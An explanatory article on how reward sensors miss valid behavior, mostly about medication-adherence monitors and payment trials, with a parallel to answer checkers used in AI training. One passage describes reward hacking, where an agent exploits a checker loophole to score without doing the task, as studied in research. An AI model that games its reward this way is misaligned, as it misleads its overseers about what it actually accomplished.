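# Reward signals that penalize valid behavior their sensors cannot observe

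## How a reward sensor can punish valid work

A reward sensor is a device or program whose record of behavior determines a payment, a grade or, for an AI system, a training signal. A pill bottle cap is a reward sensor if it logs each opening and a health program pays for the openings. Another example is a program that compares a language model's answer with an answer key. Trials, schools and AI laboratories use these sensors because human observers cost far more.

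A sensor registers only some trace of the behavior, and there is often more than one way to do a job. If a valid method leaves no trace the sensor can register, the sensor has a blind spot, and anyone who uses that method does the work but doesn't get the reward.

### From the pill to the payment

Suppose a patient is prescribed a daily statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Every Sunday she sorts the week's pills into a box with seven compartments, and she takes one every evening without ever missing a dose. Then she joins a program that mails her a "smart" bottle and pays her for taking the statin, but she keeps using her box.

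This patient is fictional, but the payment terms come from a real trial. Barankay, Reese and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Patient Financial Incentives on Statin Adherence and Lipid Control*, mailed patients bottles that sent a wireless signal to a server at each opening. One opening a day counted as adherence, the medical word for taking a drug as directed. Patients in one arm of the trial began each 30-day month with $45 in a virtual account and lost $1.50 for every nonadherent day. They could also win a daily sweepstakes, but only on adherent days. Between the patient's pill and her money lie five steps:

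1. She swallows the pill. This is the behavior the program wants.
2. The behavior leaves traces: an empty compartment, some drug in her blood, in time a lower cholesterol reading. A moved bottle cap is not among them.
3. The sensor, here the cap, responds to openings and to nothing else, so it sends no signal.
4. A scoring rule on the server checks for at least one opening that day and, without one, enters "nonadherent".
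5. The reward follows the entry. Her account drops by $1.50, and she gets a message about the prize she missed.

After thirty days of taking every dose, she has lost the whole $45. If she fills the box from the smart bottle, she keeps $6, because the bottle records four openings, one for each Sunday in the month. *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria* (Mason, Cho and colleagues, 2022) lists this habit of removing several doses at once, called "pocket dosing", among the known sources of error in electronic bottles.

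Some patients in the trial already had settled routines. In *Qualitative Exploration of Barriers to Statin Adherence and Lipid Control*, Barankay, Reese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 54 participants, half of whom had greatly improved cholesterol. Eight of those 27 complained that the bottle interfered with their existing routine. One kept all the evening medicines together and now had to "go to 2 places". These complaints show that using the monitored bottle was an extra burden for some people who were already managing well, though they don't prove that the eight took pills outside it.

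### Where silence turns into a missed dose

Nothing false is recorded before the fourth step. The cap sent no signal because nobody opened it. An electronic bottle can signal only that it was opened, not that a dose was skipped. The server therefore receives nothing whether the patient forgot her pill, used a pillbox, removed today's dose from the bottle yesterday to carry with her, or has a broken cap. The scoring rule marks all four cases as "not done".

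*Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy* (Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues, 2008) states the assumption behind such records, which is that patients swallow the prescribed dose immediately each time they unscrew the cap. If patients take pills from another source, the record overstates how many doses they missed. The study, which followed kidney-transplant patients, also shows that a scoring rule can allow for uncertainty. Patients wrote down mismatches between openings and doses, and the researchers excluded periods when a patient hadn't used the bottle, such as a two-week holiday, instead of counting those days as missed.

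A different sensor can have the same problem. In *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence*, Fanaroff, Clark and colleagues (2026) point out that electronic bottles do not suit people who use pill boxes. Their trial needed a method that was easier to scale, so it asked patients by text message whether they had taken their medicines. Patients in the game arm got 90 points each week and lost 10 for each day they did not report taking them. Those who kept 70 or more moved up a level, and the rest moved down. The researchers assumed that anyone who did not answer had not taken the medicines, so a patient who took every pill but ignored three texts would finish the week with 60 points and drop a level. *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* used an electronic pillbox with separate compartments,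 but it could not record doses taken from a take-away box, a pocket or a purse, so the researchers had to ask patients to log those doses.

### The same steps in AI training

A language model's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose what text to generate. Training adjusts the policy to raise a reward, a number that scores each output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker sets the reward by marking each output as a pass or a fail. The checker, which research papers usually call a "verifier", is a program or sometimes a second model.

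The steps in the pill-bottle example also apply to checking mathematics answers. Here the behavior is solving the problem, and the trace is the text of the answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a mathematics checker as a program that extracts part of that text, normalizes it (by stripping stray spaces, for instance) and compares it with the reference answer. Each operation can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a simple example. The numbers 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but a checker that compares characters may reject one when the answer key holds the other. The model then gets zero for a correct answer, and training makes such answers less likely.

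A checker can crash or run out of time on a correct answer. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections and reports the share of inputs on which each checker returned a verdict. A training program that gives zero reward in both cases treats a missing verdict as a rejection, just as the server records a missed dose when a pill bottle sends no signal.

### Counting what the sensor gets wrong

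Suppose a researcher follows some patients for 1,000 patient-days and knows, for every day, whether the patient took the pill. The numbers are invented.

| | Cap records an opening | Cap records nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient took the pill | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Patient did not take it | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

A false negative is valid behavior that the sensor records as absent or wrong, and the table has 135. A false positive is absent or wrong behavior that the sensor records as valid. The table has 10, perhaps from patients who opened the bottle to show it to a friend. Sensitivity, the share of valid behavior that the sensor records as valid, is 765 out of 900, or 85%. The miss rate is the remaining 15%. Specificity, the share of invalid behavior that the sensor records as invalid, is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

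Those rates are calculated along the rows, while the column of silent days gives the share of rejections that were wrong. The cap recorded nothing on 225 days, and the patient had taken the pill on 135 of them, so 60% of the rejections were wrong. That is four times the miss rate. If the patients had taken only 500 of the 1,000 pills, the same cap would have produced 75 false negatives and 450 correct silences, and the share of wrong rejections would have fallen to one in seven. A silent cap is therefore weaker evidence of a missed pill when patients take their pills more reliably.

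Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected model responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, which is easy to confuse with the share of correct answers that were rejected. Calculating the second share would also require knowing how many correct answers the checker accepted.

Youden's J combines the two rows into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here it is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. If every recorded day pays a dollar, taking the pill earns 85 cents on average and skipping it earns 10, and the 75-cent difference is J in dollars. A perfect sensor has a J of 1, while a sensor with a J of 0 rewards valid and invalid behavior equally on average. Gupta and Joshi give the equivalent result for RLVR. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, they multiply the average reward gap between right and wrong answers by J.

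To fill in a real table, researchers need a reference standard, a more trusted and usually more expensive measure such as a urine drug test or expert grading. A validation study compares a sensor's records with a reference standard for the same behavior. Medication monitoring is useful to study because its researchers have compared sensors with independent evidence for decades. That evidence has its own faults, and Mason and colleagues note that no method of measuring adherence is accepted as the standard across settings.

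### Noise, blind spots and unearned rewards

The table does not reveal why 135 doses went unrecorded, and for the patients the reason matters more than the count.

If the cap has a weak radio that loses 15% of all openings at random, every patient has the same chance of losing a reward for a pill they took. Everyone still earns far more by taking the pill than by skipping it, and the losses roughly even out over a few months. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise in RLVR similarly. The chance of a grading error may depend on whether the answer is truly correct, but not otherwise on the question or the output.

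Alternatively, the radio may work perfectly, with 765 doses taken from the bottle and the other 135 from pillboxes. The table would be the same, but the miss rate would be zero for bottle users and 100% for pillbox users. With a sensitivity of zero, J on the pillbox route cannot rise above zero, so these patients earn no more for swallowing the pill than for skipping it. This error is route-dependent. Egashira and colleagues use the broader term "systematic" for errors that depend on the question and the output, and they built two checkers with purely systematic errors. One rejects correct answers that contain a common piece of formula markup, and the other rejects correct answers in English. A policy can learn to avoid such errors, unlike random ones, by changing its format or language, much as a patient can move her pills into the bottle.

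The opposite failure is rewarding work that wasn't done. A patient can open the bottle each evening, collect the payment and leave the pill inside. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to get high reward without solving the intended task. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for this case too, which passes any output containing a chosen word, whether or not the answer is correct.

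People confuse blind spots with hacking partly because someone whose valid work the sensor can't observe may do something that looks like cheating. Denhaerynck and colleagues mention patients who take their medicine from another source, such as a pillbox, and open the monitored bottle only to trigger the cap, some of them too quickly for it to register. These patients took their medicine, so when the cap does register the opening, the record is accurate. A stricter sensor, such as one that also weighed the bottle, would catch patients who leave the pill inside, but it would also stop rewarding those who took their pill from a pillbox.

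### When the unusual route does not count

Sometimes it is correct for a sensor to reject an unusual method, because using the expected method was part of the task. Educational testing has terms for this distinction, because examiners must decide which changes to a test are fair to students with disabilities. *NCME's Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities Slides* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education, separates target skills, which the test is meant to measure, from access skills, which a student needs to get at the questions. Reading small print is an access skill in a mathematics exam but the target skill in an eye test. Similarly, the American Psychological Association defines an accommodation as a change that opens the test to more people but "does not alter the construct being measured", as quoted in the editorial *Some Thoughts and Considerations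 on Accommodations in Testing*.

One workable test of a route that a sensor requires is whether anyone would still insist on it if the sensor did not exist. A required file format usually passes, because another program has to load the file and can't use the right numbers in the wrong format. A witnessed dose also passes. In directly observed therapy, the patient swallows the drug in front of a health care provider, and a pill swallowed alone at home lacks the observation that the arrangement exists to provide. A video call still provides that observation. Mason and colleagues describe video as a substitute for the in-person version, so a rule that accepted only clinic visits would probably be rejecting a valid route.

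Timing can also be part of the task. In another arm of the statin trial, Barankay and colleagues paid the full prize only if the patient took the pill before the daily reminder, and half if the patient took it later. That arm was meant to build a routine that patients start by themselves. A pill taken after the reminder is not evidence of such a routine, though it presumably works just as well on cholesterol.

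Whether a behavior is valid also depends on what the program pays for. In *Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both on Cholesterol Level*, Reese, Barankay and colleagues (2021) paid one group of statin patients for opening their pill bottles daily. They paid patients in another group $126 each time their LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins target, had fallen by at least 10 mg/dL in three months. A patient who takes up running instead of taking the statin fails the first task, but running is a legitimate way to try to earn the second payment. Reese and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage of paying for outcomes.

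In many cases, it is unclear whether an AI checker has wrongly rejected an answer or correctly enforced the task's specification. Xin treats a required box or particular units as part of the specification, so a checker that enforces them has no defect. Rejecting a correct answer over a trailing period counts as a defect, because no reasonable specification gives the period mathematical meaning. Xin concedes that these classifications are judgment calls and published them so that others could contest them.

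The pillbox patient is a mixed case too. Trial staff asked every participant to use the electronic bottle, and the program might fairly refuse to pay her for ignoring that instruction. But the instruction was for measurement, and the treatment works the same whichever container the pill comes from. Her record still wrongly lists thirty days as nonadherent, and a doctor who used it to decide whether to change her prescription would be relying on false information.

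## How medication monitors miss doses that were taken

Most medication monitors, like the pill-bottle cap, detect something the patient does at about the time of swallowing. Each kind can fail to record a dose that was taken, but in a different way.

An electronic pillbox senses only its lid, so, like the cap, it can't tell when patients swallow pills that they took out early or keep somewhere else. In *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB*, some South African tuberculosis patients described taking pills out of a smart box before work and swallowing them at work. The box then logs the right day but a slightly wrong hour. If they had packed the pills the night before, the box would have logged an opening on the wrong day and none on the right one.

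99DOTS, which India's tuberculosis program has used since 2015, monitors doses through phone calls. The program wraps each blister pack of pills in a paper envelope. When the patient pushes out a dose, a perforated flap breaks and uncovers a phone number. The patient calls it free of charge, and a computer logs the dose. The patient can take the pill anywhere, but someone has to call every day for about six months. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) attributes missing calls to weak signal, lack of access to a phone and weariness with the technology.

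Network failures can also leave a taken dose unrecorded. *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* (Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which patients sent a text message for each dose or used a smart pillbox. The pillbox stored a record of each opening and uploaded it when the connection returned. The system did not resend text messages that failed to arrive, so those doses went unrecorded unless a health worker added them.

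An ingestible chip comes closest to sensing whether a patient has swallowed a pill. Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019), in *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy*, tested tuberculosis pills that each carried a chip about a millimeter across. Once swallowed, the chip switches on and signals to an adhesive patch on the patient's torso, which passes the signal to a phone. It doesn't matter which container the pill came from, but the system misses any pill that lacks a chip or is swallowed when the patient isn't wearing the patch.

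### What transplant patients wrote down

Denhaerynck and colleagues set out four assumptions that have to hold before a bottle cap can give an unbiased picture of pill-taking:

- The cap works.
- Each opening goes with an immediate dose of the right size.
- Monitoring doesn't change how patients take their medicine.
- Patients who agree to monitoring resemble those who don't.

They tested all four on kidney-transplant patients at two Swiss clinics, who used monitored bottles for three months. The final sample had 250 people.

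Sixty-one patients dropped their caps with no visible effect on the data, and only one cap (0.4% of the sample) failed. Its owner said he took his drug more faithfully than the record suggested, so an investigator tested the cap by unscrewing it for a week, and it recorded no openings. The cap had recorded every expected opening in the first two weeks and then gradually stopped. Without the patient's complaint, its record would have looked just like that of a patient losing interest in his treatment.

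The second assumption failed for most people. Of the 249 patients with working caps, 155 (62%) reported at least one mismatch between openings and doses. But the researchers made only 1,084 corrections to a database of 44,761 events, or 2.4%. (The paper gives 2.4 as the average number of corrections per person, but 1,084 corrections among 249 people come to about 4.4 each.) Of the corrections, 28% involved pills that patients had taken out early and swallowed later, usually because they were going out, traveling or attending a meeting. Other patients had used another supply, opened the wrong bottle or shown the device to visitors.

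The researchers corrected single events using the patients' notes, and also interviewed patients at the end to identify whole periods when they hadn't used the bottle. They removed these periods for 23 patients, an average of 13.6 days each, and reported that this raised the average share of correctly dosed days from 92.9% to 96.3%. The size of that increase is puzzling, because the removed days total only about 313, under 2% of all the days in the study. The direction of the change therefore seems more reliable than its size.

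The researchers also used the interview to give each patient a quality score. Patients who had followed the instructions strictly got five points. Those who had departed from them got four if their notes were complete, three if their notes were incomplete and two if they had none. Patients who had used neither the bottle nor the form properly got one. The researchers dropped the 34 patients who scored one or two. The 62% is therefore a low estimate, if anything, because all 34 had admitted to departing from the instructions. Adding them back would raise the share of patients with a known problem to about two in three.

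All of this depends on what patients chose to report. Someone who forgot a pill could write that they took it from another supply, and Denhaerynck and colleagues note that patients who skip medicine probably keep poor notes as well. The researchers still argue for using the notes. If a patient reports leaving the bottle at home during a holiday, they think that ignoring the report and relying blindly on the cap is less accurate. That seems right for estimating adherence across a group, though a program that paid patients for taking doses would have more reason to worry about invented excuses.

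The third assumption also looked doubtful. The odds of a missed dose rose by about 30% a month over the whole study. Recorded adherence fell over the first five weeks and then leveled off, probably because patients were unusually careful while the bottle was new. About a fifth of them said that monitoring had improved their pill-taking. But the effect was small. Leaving out the first 35 days lowered the average share of correctly dosed days from 96.7% to 96.3%, and the study had no unmonitored group for comparison.

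In the test of the fourth assumption, 38.5% of patients who declined the electronic bottle used a pill organizer, compared with 25.1% of those who accepted it. Organizer users, whose usual way of taking pills the bottle's cap couldn't observe, were more likely to stay out of the study. A validation study that recruits volunteers can therefore underestimate how badly a sensor would perform if everyone had to use it.

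### Phone calls checked against urine

Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy*, checked the Indian phone system with a urine test, which doesn't depend on the patient's notes. They enrolled tuberculosis patients at clinics in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore, waited at least three weeks, and then made one unannounced home visit to each patient on a randomly chosen day. At the visit they collected urine and tested it for isoniazid, a standard tuberculosis drug.

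The urine test detects isoniazid in nearly all patients between 6 and 48 hours after a dose and in almost none after 72 hours. Thomas and colleagues therefore counted a patient as adherent by phone if the patient had reported a dose 6 to 48 hours before the visit, and as nonadherent if the last reported dose was more than 72 hours old. They left out patients whose only recent calls fell in periods when the test gives variable results.

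That left 597 patients. The counts below come from *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, a systematic review by Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024). They include only doses that patients reported themselves, not those that health workers added.

| | Adherent by phone | Nonadherent by phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid in urine | 368 | 157 | 525 |
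| No isoniazid in urine | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| Total | 396 | 201 | 597 |

If the urine test is right, which it nearly always is for recent doses, the phone system missed 157 of the 525 patients who were taking the drug, a sensitivity of 70%. It correctly identified 44 of the 72 who weren't, a specificity of 61%. The other 28 had presumably called without taking their pills. Youden's J is 0.31, so a dollar paid for each recent call would earn patients who had taken the drug only 31 cents more, on average, than patients who hadn't.

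The phone record was less accurate for silent patients. It flagged 201 people as nonadherent, but 157 of them had isoniazid in their urine, so 78% of these rejections were wrong. A health worker who followed up ten silent patients would find about two who had stopped taking the drug.

A missing call is some evidence that a patient is not taking the drug. Urine tests found no isoniazid in 12% of the whole sample and in 22% of the patients who did not call. Patients who did not call were therefore nearly twice as likely as the average patient to be off the drug, but each was still probably taking it.

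Sensitivity also differed by HIV status. It was 65% among the 287 patients with HIV and 74% among the 310 without it, so the system missed a larger share of the valid pill-taking among patients with HIV. But a smaller share of its rejections were wrong for these patients (72%, against about 87% for the rest), because fewer of them were taking the drug (83% against 93%). A program that judged the system only by its flags would wrongly conclude that it worked better for patients with HIV.

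This difference may not be due to HIV itself, because all the patients with HIV came from clinics in Chennai and Vellore, while all the others came from Mumbai. Phone coverage, clinic staff or the way each clinic explained the system could equally be responsible.

Calling seems to have dropped off faster than pill-taking. Among patients in their first two months of treatment, 71% had made a recent call, compared with 64% of those in later months, a borderline difference (p = 0.051). The share with isoniazid in their urine barely differed, at 90% and 87%, which is well within chance. Each patient had only one visit, so the two groups were different people, but the pattern is what one would expect if people got tired of calling before they got tired of taking the drug.

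The true miss rate in the wider program may be higher than 30%. Researchers failed to enroll or find 22% of eligible patients, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that the patients who took part were more engaged with their care and the phone system than those who didn't.

### Changing the scoring rule

The rule may have been at fault, because a single call in two days is a crude measure. A rule that used more of the call record might separate the two groups better. Subbaraman and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the first analysis, tried a stricter version on the same cohort. They counted patients as adherent only if they had called on at least two of the three days ending six hours before the visit.

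Sensitivity fell to 61% and specificity rose to 70%, while J stayed at 0.31. The stricter rule caught more of the patients who had stopped but also wrongly flagged more of those who hadn't, and the wrong-rejection share rose slightly to 82%. Subbaraman and colleagues also tried 14 days of calls, which did no better than three days.

The breakdown by number of silent days helps explain this. Of the 191 patients who hadn't called at all in the three days, 154 had isoniazid in their urine. So even among patients with no calls, the most extreme case the rule could measure, about four in five were taking the drug. No cutoff on the number of calls can fix that, because many patients had stopped using the phone system but continued treatment.

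Subbaraman and colleagues compared the calls with three cheaper measures collected at the home visit. They asked patients when they last missed a dose, and counted any admitted lapse during treatment as a sign of nonadherence. They also asked about doses on each of the previous four days and took a quick look at the remaining pills.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Wrong-rejection share |
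|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' phone calls | 61% | 70% | 0.31 | 82% |
| Question about the last missed dose | 78% | 52% | 0.30 | 76% |
| Recall of the last four days | 97% | 23% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Quick look at remaining pills | 89% | 21% | 0.10 | 80% |

One question did about as well as the phone system by this measure. The four-day recall almost never flagged patients who were taking the drug, but it also missed about three quarters of those who weren't. Patients may find it easier to admit to a lapse some weeks ago than to one yesterday. Researchers collected these answers during a surprise visit, so the results might differ if a clinic asked the same question at a scheduled appointment or attached a reward to the answer.

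### What the wider evidence adds

Zary and colleagues screened 5,692 records and found only 13 studies that checked a digital monitor for tuberculosis treatment against a reference standard in at least 20 people. Four tested phone-call envelopes like those of 99DOTS, five tested digital pillboxes, and the rest tested ingestible sensors, software that assessed videos of patients taking pills, and a mobile app.

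The review reports sensitivities from 70% to 94% for the phone-call envelopes, but its table also lists 61%, from Subbaraman and colleagues. The text probably bases its range on the three other studies because that study reanalyzed the cohort of Thomas and colleagues. Including the reanalysis gives a range of 61% to 94%, which reflects how much sensitivity can vary with the scoring rule as well as with the patients. It also raises the upper end of the specificity range from 61% to 70%.

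The highest sensitivity, 94%, and the lowest specificity, 0%, deserve some suspicion. Both come from a Philippine conference abstract on 103 patients. Only two of them had no isoniazid in their urine, and both had called, so the specificity figure is almost uninformative. A Tanzanian study of 197 patients is more useful because its result was close to the Indian one. Its sensitivity was 77%, and 41 of the 52 patients with no recent call had taken the drug, a wrong-rejection share of 79%.

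Pillbox results varied even more, from 25% to 99% sensitivity against pill counts. Some of this variation comes from the setting. One study in the review gave the same type of pillbox to people in four countries on a twelve-dose course of preventive treatment, and counted them as adherent if the box recorded at least eleven doses. Sensitivity was 96% in the United States and Spain and 100% in a small Chinese group. In South Africa it was 54%, because 21 of 46 adherent patients were wrongly classed as non-adherent. The device and the rule were the same, so the gap must come from the patients' circumstances or how they used the box.

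A medication monitor may miss doses if patients have no reason to use it. *Baseline determinants of adherence for drug-sensitive TB treatment*, a South African cohort study, notes that participants in its control group had no incentive to keep their medicine in the smart pillbox, so the pillbox's record may have understated how much they took.

Much of the rest of the variation comes from requiring a perfect record. In a study of 37 Tanzanian patients, the pillbox had a sensitivity of 25% when researchers required it to record every dose and 79% when they required 95% of doses, while specificity fell from 69% to 15%. If a pillbox has a 99% chance of recording each swallowed dose, independently of the others, it has only about an 18% chance (0.99^168) of recording all 168 daily doses in a six-month course. More than four in five patients who never missed a pill would therefore have at least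 one missed dose on their record.

Tuwabunze, Msaji and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal complexity in missed doses of rifampicin-sensitive anti-tuberculosis treatment*, followed 198 Tanzanian patients through a 168-dose course. Monthly pill counts showed 63.1% of patients taking every dose, but pillbox data showed only 34.3%. When the researchers reanalyzed the pillbox data with assumptions more favorable to patients, including a different treatment of "pocket doses" (pills removed early to take later), the figure rose to 41.4%. Pillbox errors may not explain all of the remaining gap, because patients can make a pill count look perfect by throwing pills away. The two measures agreed for 94% of patients on whether they had taken at least 80% of their doses. A program that pays for unbroken streaks would therefore penalize patients for occasional sensor errors far more than one that pays for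 reaching 80%.

There is also evidence that a pillbox can miss very few taken doses in ordinary use. In a Chinese study that Zary and colleagues include, researchers made unannounced home visits to 319 tuberculosis patients and tested their urine for rifampicin. Of the 209 who tested positive, 208 had opened their pillbox in the previous 24 hours.

Zary and colleagues consider recording doses that weren't taken more worrying for patients' health, because it can hide someone who needs help. But they write that false reports of missed doses also do harm. Health workers can't follow up on every flag, and they may start to ignore the data altogether. They then overlook patients who have stopped treatment, even when the monitor has flagged them correctly.

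### From the laboratory to daily life

The same kinds of device perform much better in laboratory tests. In *How Accurate Are Electronic Monitoring Devices?* (2010), De Bleser, De Geest and colleagues tested 50 electronic bottle caps by opening them on a fixed schedule, usually twice a day, for three weeks. The 25 caps with 18-month batteries missed 33 of 1,050 openings, about 3%, and the 25 with two-year batteries missed none. Neither group recorded an opening that hadn't happened.

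The researcher always removed the cap, waited three seconds and put it back, because the manufacturer specifies at least three seconds for an opening to register. A patient in a hurry may not wait that long. This kind of laboratory test only measures how often the cap fails when someone uses it correctly, so it can't show how often people take their pills some other way.

In *Validation of the Sensal Health MyAide™ Smart Dock Medication Adherence Device*, Wallace, Ganna and Aparasu (2025) evaluated a dock that weighs the pill bottle each time it is returned and calculates how many pills were removed. After training and practice, three graduate students removed mints from a bottle 144 times and logged each removal. The dock's count matched their logs every time, and its recorded timing matched 99% of the time.

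The dock could detect from the bottle's weight that a week's supply had left it on Sunday, and a scoring rule could then give credit for the week. The test didn't examine whether patients would put the bottle back on the dock every time, or use that bottle at all.

The ingestible chip's measured detection rate depends on which days researchers count. Browne and colleagues had health workers watch 77 patients swallow their pills and compared those observations with the electronic record. The system detected 99.3% of the doses, excluding days when the patch was off or disconnected. A patient at home would lose credit for doses taken on those days. The figure is a good estimate of how well the chip and patch work together, but it leaves out the main reason they miss doses.

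In the second stage of the study, Browne and colleagues randomly assigned 61 patients to the chip system or to visits from health workers. They counted any day without a patch as a day without a confirmed dose. The chip system confirmed 93% of prescribed doses. Patients presumably skipped some of the other 7%, so 93% isn't the system's sensitivity, which is the share of taken doses that it detects.

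Human observation often serves as the reference standard, but the health workers confirmed only 63% of doses, mainly because they didn't work on weekends or holidays. After the researchers excluded those days and the doses that doctors had put on hold, the figures were 95.6% for the chip and 92.7% for the health workers.

A more recent trial of a different digital pill suggests how well such systems work when patients manage the equipment themselves. In *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver*, Nimbalkar, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a month's supply of HIV-prevention pills with sensors inside and a reader to wear on the wrist. One reader broke down, and two participants didn't return their bottles. Pill counts indicated that the other twelve swallowed 343 doses, of which the system recorded 278, or 81%. Participants could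 enter a dose by hand if the reader missed it, so the reader alone may have detected fewer. The 81% rate is far below 99.3%, though the comparison is loose because the devices and reference standards differ and the sample is only twelve people.

An imperfect electronic pillbox can still track who is taking a medication better than pill counts do. In *Feasibility, acceptability and validity of electronic adherence monitoring among adolescents in Zimbabwe* (2026), Dzavakwa, Mackworth-Young and colleagues gave electronic pillboxes to 97 adolescents with HIV who were taking a weekly vitamin D supplement or a placebo. Among the 50 who received the supplement, the pillbox record explained 42% of the variation in blood vitamin D, while pill counts explained 10%.

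Eighteen participants opened the box fewer times than the number of tablets they had taken according to the pill count. In interviews, a few participants said they had first finished tablets they already had at home. One had lifted out the inner tray and taken his tablets from that, opening the device only three or four times, because he thought it was just for storage. The box also recorded extra openings when siblings played with it or participants kept their daily HIV medicine in it. Even when records correlate well across a group, one person's record can be badly wrong, which matters because rewards are given to individuals.

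Alacapa and colleagues analyzed the routine use of medication monitors by 9,511 tuberculosis patients in five countries, covering nearly 1.4 million treatment days. On about 220,000 of those days, the patient's device produced no signal. Health workers who followed up recorded 71% of these days as doses taken and less than 2% as doses missed, with no information on the rest. These records relied on what patients said, so the true number of missed doses was surely higher. But a program that scored every day without a signal as a missed dose would have contradicted its own health workers' records on more than 150,000 days.

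The same drop in accuracy appears outside medication monitoring. Hospitals use electronic systems to check whether staff clean their hands, and developers often test these systems under controlled conditions first. In *IoT‐Based Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring System and Validation of Its Effectiveness*, accuracy was 100% in a space without interference, 82.2% in a clinical environment and 72% in actual use in an intensive care unit. The developers blamed interference, user behavior and, above all, limitations of the surroundings. They expect that tracking staff locations better would help.

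Patel, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Badge-Based Automated Hand Hygiene Monitoring System*, tested a commercial system in four hospital units in two stages. First, investigators walked planned routes and performed 336 actions. This exposed badly installed soap detectors in one unit, and after repairs the accuracy was 99.7%. Then they watched employees at work and compared 259 behaviors with the system's data. Accuracy fell to 91% overall, and to 84% in the cardiac care unit. These figures combine missed behavior with falsely recorded behavior, so they don't give a miss rate. Only this second stage showed that the repaired system worked less well in intensive care than on the general wards.

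## What happened when patients were paid for opening a pill bottle

In most studies of medication monitors, a wrong entry has no consequences for the patient. In two large trials at the University of Pennsylvania, however, patients could earn money when the bottle recorded an opening. They opened it on many more days than unpaid patients did, but the researchers couldn't show that their cholesterol fell any further.

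### A lottery tied to the cap

Barankay and colleagues enrolled 805 people who had statin prescriptions and high cholesterol but often missed doses. Everyone received an electronic bottle and a daily reminder, so the groups differed only in how they could earn money. For six months, patients in the simple lottery group had a 1% chance of $100 and an 18% chance of $10 each day they opened the bottle, worth $2.80 on average. The deadline group had the same lottery but won only half as much if they took the pill after the reminder. In the deposit group, the lottery was worth half as much, and a $45 monthly deposit made up the difference. The control group earned nothing for opening the bottle.

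A patient in the deposit group who took every pill from her own pillbox would lose the whole $45 each month and miss a lottery worth about $1.40 a day, or $42 a month. Over six months she would lose about $522. A patient who took no statin would lose the same amount, while one who opened the bottle every day and threw the pills away would lose nothing.

| Group | Days with an opening, all six months | Days with an opening, last 30 days | LDL fall at 6 months (mg/dL) | LDL fall at 12 months (mg/dL) |
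|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69% | 59% | 37.2 | 33.6 |
| Simple lottery | 84% | 77% | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Deadline lottery | 86% | 83% | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| Lottery and deposit | 87% | 84% | 36.5 | 36.5 |

The main outcome was LDL cholesterol at 12 months, six months after the payments stopped, because the researchers wanted to know whether the habit would last. The six-month figures are a better test of whether the extra openings were extra doses. By the last month of payments, the gap in opening rates between the control group and the other groups had grown to 18–25 percentage points. But the control group had the largest average fall in cholesterol at six months, though the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance.

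Barankay and colleagues also compared patients whose bottles recorded openings on the same share of days. LDL fell by 6.2 mg/dL more in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 12.0). Unrecorded doses could explain this gap, since a control patient whose bottle recorded openings on 70% of days might have taken 85% of her pills.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis was exploratory and the interval almost includes zero. The result also largely repeats what the table already shows. LDL fell by about 2 mg/dL more in the control group than in the paid groups, and the other 4 or so come from adjusting for the controls' fewer openings. Patients with equal records may also differ in other ways. Someone who opens the bottle on 85% of days without pay may be more careful about diet than someone who does so for a lottery. Randomization doesn't remove this problem,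 because the comparison matches patients on how often they opened the bottle, which the payments had already changed.

### Paying for openings, cholesterol or both

Reese and colleagues ran a second trial with 764 similar patients and a year of payments. One group had a daily lottery for opening the pill bottle, worth $1.40 a day on average. Another could earn $126 every three months for lower LDL. A third had both schemes at half value. Patients in each group could expect to earn at most about $504 over the year.

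| Group | Days with an opening | LDL fall at 12 months (mg/dL) | Extra fall compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 36.9 | |
| Pay for openings | 83% | 40.0 | 3.1 (−3.7 to 9.9) |
| Pay for lower cholesterol | 70% | 41.6 | 4.7 (−2.0 to 11.4) |
| Pay for both | 80% | 42.8 | 5.8 (−0.7 to 12.4) |

Patients opened their pill bottles more often only in the two groups that earned money for doing so. Patients who earned money only for lower cholesterol opened the bottle no more often than controls, and their cholesterol fell about as much as it did in the openings group. None of the cholesterol differences was statistically significant.

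Reese and colleagues think it plausible that patients who were paid for bottle openings "shifted from using their regular pill boxes to using the smart pill bottles". Barankay and colleagues suggested that some control patients in the earlier trial may have taken their pills from other bottles because they had no financial reason to use the study bottle.

A small share of such patients could explain the control group's result. Suppose everyone in the first trial took 85% of their doses, and one control patient in five always used a pillbox. The control group's bottles would then record openings on 68% of days, close to the actual 69%. Among the Swiss transplant patients who accepted an electronic bottle, a quarter used pill organizers, so one in five is realistic.

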